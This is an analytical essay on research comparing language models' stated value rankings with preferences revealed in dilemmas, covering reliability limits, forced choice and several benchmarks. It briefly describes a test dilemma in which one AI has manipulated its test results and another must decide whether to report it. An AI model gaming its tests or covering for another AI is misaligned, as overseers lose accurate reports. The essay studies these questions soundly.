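Comparisons between values come closer to a true ranking. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, derived from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. These aren't Schwartz's values, so the results can't be placed on his circle. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the values in each of the 120 possible pairs, in both orders and with five question templates, such as "Which is more important to uphold", for a total of 1,200 questions.

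The ranking to compare with the stated one came from AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. In one, the system must decide whether to report another AI that has manipulated its test results, even though shutting that AI down would halt promising medical trials. A language model labelled the values supporting each action. Each choice by the tested model counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action over those supporting the rejected one, and an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, turned the wins and losses into a ranking. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed", as opposed to stated.

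The Spearman correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th in their stated rankings and first in their revealed ones. If the other 15 values had kept their order, the correlation would still have been about .73, which means many of them must have moved too.

Both correlations are negative, but with only 16 values the estimates are imprecise. An approximate 95% interval runs from −.70 to .21 for Claude and from −.58 to .40 for GPT-4o. The data are about as consistent with no correlation as with a weak negative one. They do rule out a strong positive correlation.

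Such a result can have three causes. Noise may have distorted one or both rankings. The two rankings may measure different things, or the same thing in different contexts. Or the model may really be inconsistent, stating one priority and acting on another when the question is the same.

### How much can noise explain?

Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate, as it did for values and donations in Kovač and colleagues' study. With reliabilities rel₁ and rel₂, the highest correlation we can expect is

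r_max = √(rel₁ · rel₂).

The correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by this limit, as with the Norwegian moral-foundations scores.

Chiu and colleagues measured how well each model's stated rankings agreed across the five templates, and how well its revealed rankings agreed across the five most common contexts, such as healthcare. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. We can use these figures as rough reliabilities. The published rankings combine all the templates and contexts, so they are more reliable than a ranking from any one template or context. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much more reliable they are.

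| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, agreement across templates | .550 | .629 |
| Revealed, agreement across contexts | .762 | .692 |
| r_max with one template and one context | .65 | .66 |
| Stated, after averaging five | .86 | .89 |
| Revealed, after averaging five | .94 | .92 |
| r_max after averaging five | .90 | .91 |
| Observed correlation | −.318 | −.115 |

For Claude, using a single template and a single context limits the correlation to √(.550 × .762), or about .65. A researcher who did this and found a correlation of .60 would therefore have almost no evidence of a gap. Averaging raises the limit to √(.86 × .94), or about .90, which is the figure to compare with the published correlation of −.318. That correlation is far below both limits, and correcting it for noise by dividing by .90 gives −.35, which is still negative and further from zero. Noise therefore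 can't explain why two rankings that ought to agree are unrelated.

These limits are approximate because an agreement coefficient isn't quite a reliability coefficient. One of Chiu and colleagues' templates asks which value the model acts in favour of "in practice", and another asks which should take precedence. A model could reasonably answer them differently, and the difference would lower alpha as if it were noise. Protecting privacy more firmly in hospitals than in schools would also lower the revealed coefficient, even though that difference isn't random. Errors shared by all the templates make alpha too high. For example, if a model responds negatively to the word "protection" wherever it appears, its answers will agree across templates. These problems are unlikely to matter for a correlation below zero, but they could change how we interpret one of .5.

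The same caution applies to Chiu and colleagues' claim that revealed preferences are more consistent than stated ones. Claude scores .762 for revealed preferences and .550 for stated ones, but the first figure measures consistency across contexts and the second measures consistency across wordings. The rankings may also rest on different amounts of data, since each value appears in only 30 questions in a single template.

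### What happens when a model doesn't have to choose

The templates force the model to pick one value even if it has no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how this forced choice affects the correlation. They gave the 16 values and the dilemmas from Chiu and colleagues to 24 models, including versions of Llama, Claude, Qwen and Gemma. Under the expanded protocol, a model could also answer that the two options deserve equal weight or that it depends. They excluded these neutral answers and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one in the remaining comparisons.

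| Stated side | Revealed side | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varies widely between models |
| neutral answers allowed | forced choice | markedly higher; from about .2 to .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

Models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that forced choices mix firm preferences with arbitrary ones, and that removing the arbitrary ones produces a stated ranking that better predicts the choices in the dilemmas. When models can also stay neutral in the dilemmas, many do so most of the time, which leaves too few decisive choices for a stable ranking.

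This is good evidence that a published gap depends on the format of the questions. But arbitrary choices are probably not the whole explanation. If random noise alone had lowered Llama's correlation from .7 to .2, the reliability of its forced ranking could have been at most (.2/.7)², or about .08. The forced rankings of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were far more reliable. Unless Llama's choices were exceptionally inconsistent, the format must also have changed them systematically.

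The wording of the templates may explain some of the improvement. The new templates ask which value should have priority when the two are in tension, which is close to what a dilemma tests, while some of the original ones ask only which is more important. This difference would matter if the forced condition used the original templates, but the paper leaves unclear which set it used.

Leaving out neutral answers can also distort a ranking. Suppose a model always prefers creativity to adaptability but gives neutral answers when creativity is compared with anything else. Creativity then wins 100% of its counted comparisons and ranks above privacy, which won 20 out of 22 against a wide range of values. A method that accounts for the strength of the values each one was compared with, as Elo ratings do, would reduce this problem, but no method could produce a trustworthy order if nearly all answers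 were neutral.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to work out which values supported each action, then choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. If a model followed this instruction and labelled the actions as the researchers had, the ranking implied by its choices should have closely matched its stated ranking. The match improved for a few small models but worsened for many models, including every Claude model. Either the models didn't follow the instruction, or they labelled the actions differently from the researchers.

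### The two sides may ask different questions

The second possibility would also help to explain the original gap. A question that asks a model to choose between privacy and truthfulness names only those two values and gives no other context. In a dilemma, the action that protects privacy may also support other values, and the choice counts in privacy's favour even if one of those values caused it. If that action is usually also the lawful and cautious one, privacy will rank at the top for any cautious model, however little weight the model gives to privacy alone. Human raters confirmed that the labelled values generally support the actions, with an average of 4.25 out of 5, but this doesn't show that a value was the reason for the choice.

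The abstract question also doesn't specify whose privacy is at stake. Chiu and colleagues found that ten models' revealed rankings put privacy 5.9 places higher on average when it concerned people than when it concerned other AI systems, so a single stated rank for privacy can't match both.

If people show the same gap as models, the two measures may be causing it. Huang and colleagues compared centred PVQ-40 scores with choices in 3,000 situations that Reddit users had described. Each question offered four actions, each written to express a different one of Schwartz's values, and a value's score was the share of questions in which the respondent chose the action expressing it. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was only .32 for the ten models, and .41 for the 47 Americans.

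Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap" in both people and models. But people's and models' average profiles correlated at .91 on the PVQ and .99 on the situations. If people and models nearly agree on both measures, the low correlation between the PVQ and the situations must come mainly from a difference between the measures. The .41 also compares average profiles, so it doesn't show that individual people contradicted themselves.

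One question shows how such a difference can arise. A separated parent is upset because their three-year-old son will meet the other parent's new partner on a visit, and nobody consulted them. The options include proposing a meeting to clarify the agreement, reminding the other parent of family traditions, and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle. Most people, including those who value tradition or pleasure highly, would probably suggest the meeting. The share of choices a value receives therefore depends both on how much the respondent cares about it and on how often it leads to good advice.

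Random answers are unlikely to explain the low correlation of .32. The models' English and Chinese PVQ profiles correlated at .954 or more, and their choices in the situations correlated at .99 or more between models. If we treat these as reliabilities, r_max is about .97. The correlation of .32 is still very imprecise, because it is based on only ten values.

The models also understood the options. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to choose the action that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7% of the time. By contrast, models could hardly identify the values in the everyday answers that Song and colleagues used. The difference makes sense because language models had written each of the actions in Huang and colleagues' study to express a particular value.

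### Comparing models instead of values

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) also uses stated values to rank models. It asked eight models from 2025 to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with criteria for kindness, conservatism and deep ecology (a philosophy that values nature for its own sake). The models also answered questions from Reddit without seeing the criteria. They then judged one another's answers by those criteria, without knowing which model had written each answer. These judgements produced a score for each model.

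Chang and colleagues say that the self-ratings differ markedly from these scores, and they consider this consistent with the findings on AIRiskDilemmas. But the two studies rank different things. Chiu and colleagues rank values within one model, such as privacy above creativity, while EigenBench ranks models against each other on a given value, such as whether Gemini is kinder than Grok. A model could rank its own values correctly and still rate itself too highly on all of them.

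The published scores give a Spearman correlation between self-ratings and judgements of about .41 for kindness, −.16 for conservatism and −.04 for deep ecology. The kindness correlation rises to about .69 without Claude Sonnet 4, which gave itself the lowest rating (6.13) but came third in the judgements. Claude also gave itself the lowest ratings for conservatism and, tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for deep ecology, so it may simply use the scale more cautiously. Gemini, Qwen 3 and Grok 4 tied for the highest self-rating on kindness, at 7.00.

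The survey also measured how strongly a model agreed with a criterion, while the judges rated how well its answers met it. A person can sincerely value generosity and still be bad at practising it. With eight models and so many sources of difference, these correlations can't show that any model misreported its values.

### Finding a real inconsistency

To show that a model's actions are inconsistent with its stated values, a study has to test both for the same value in the same situation, and both answers have to stay the same when the wording changes. ValueActionLens comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Both tasks use the same country, topic and value, and on average at least 89% of a model's responses to the eight prompts matched its most common response. Random variation would rarely change the most common response, unless the variation is concentrated in a small number of pairs,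 so some of the mismatches are probably systematic.

Whether a mismatch between a stated value and a chosen action is a contradiction depends on the action. In an Indian scenario about work, a model disagreed with social power, which the prompt defined as control over others and dominance, but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. These are ordinary parts of a manager's job, and someone who dislikes dominance could do them happily. In a German scenario about politics, a model also disagreed with social power but chose to interrupt others and dominate the debate so that its own opinion would prevail, which is much harder to reconcile with its stated view.

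Counting all the mismatches treats these two cases alike. In a check of 90 sampled actions, raters from the countries concerned found that about 12% didn't correctly express the intended agreement or disagreement with the value. Such errors could account for a noticeable part of a 15% mismatch rate.

Shen and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could look for the stronger cases by keeping only the pairs in which a model gave the same stated answer with all eight prompts and chose the same action in both orders. People who hadn't seen the model's answers could then judge whether a respondent could hold the stated position and still choose that action. The share of pairs they judged incompatible would estimate the value-action gap better than the F1 score does, and it wouldn't depend on which answer is coded as 1.
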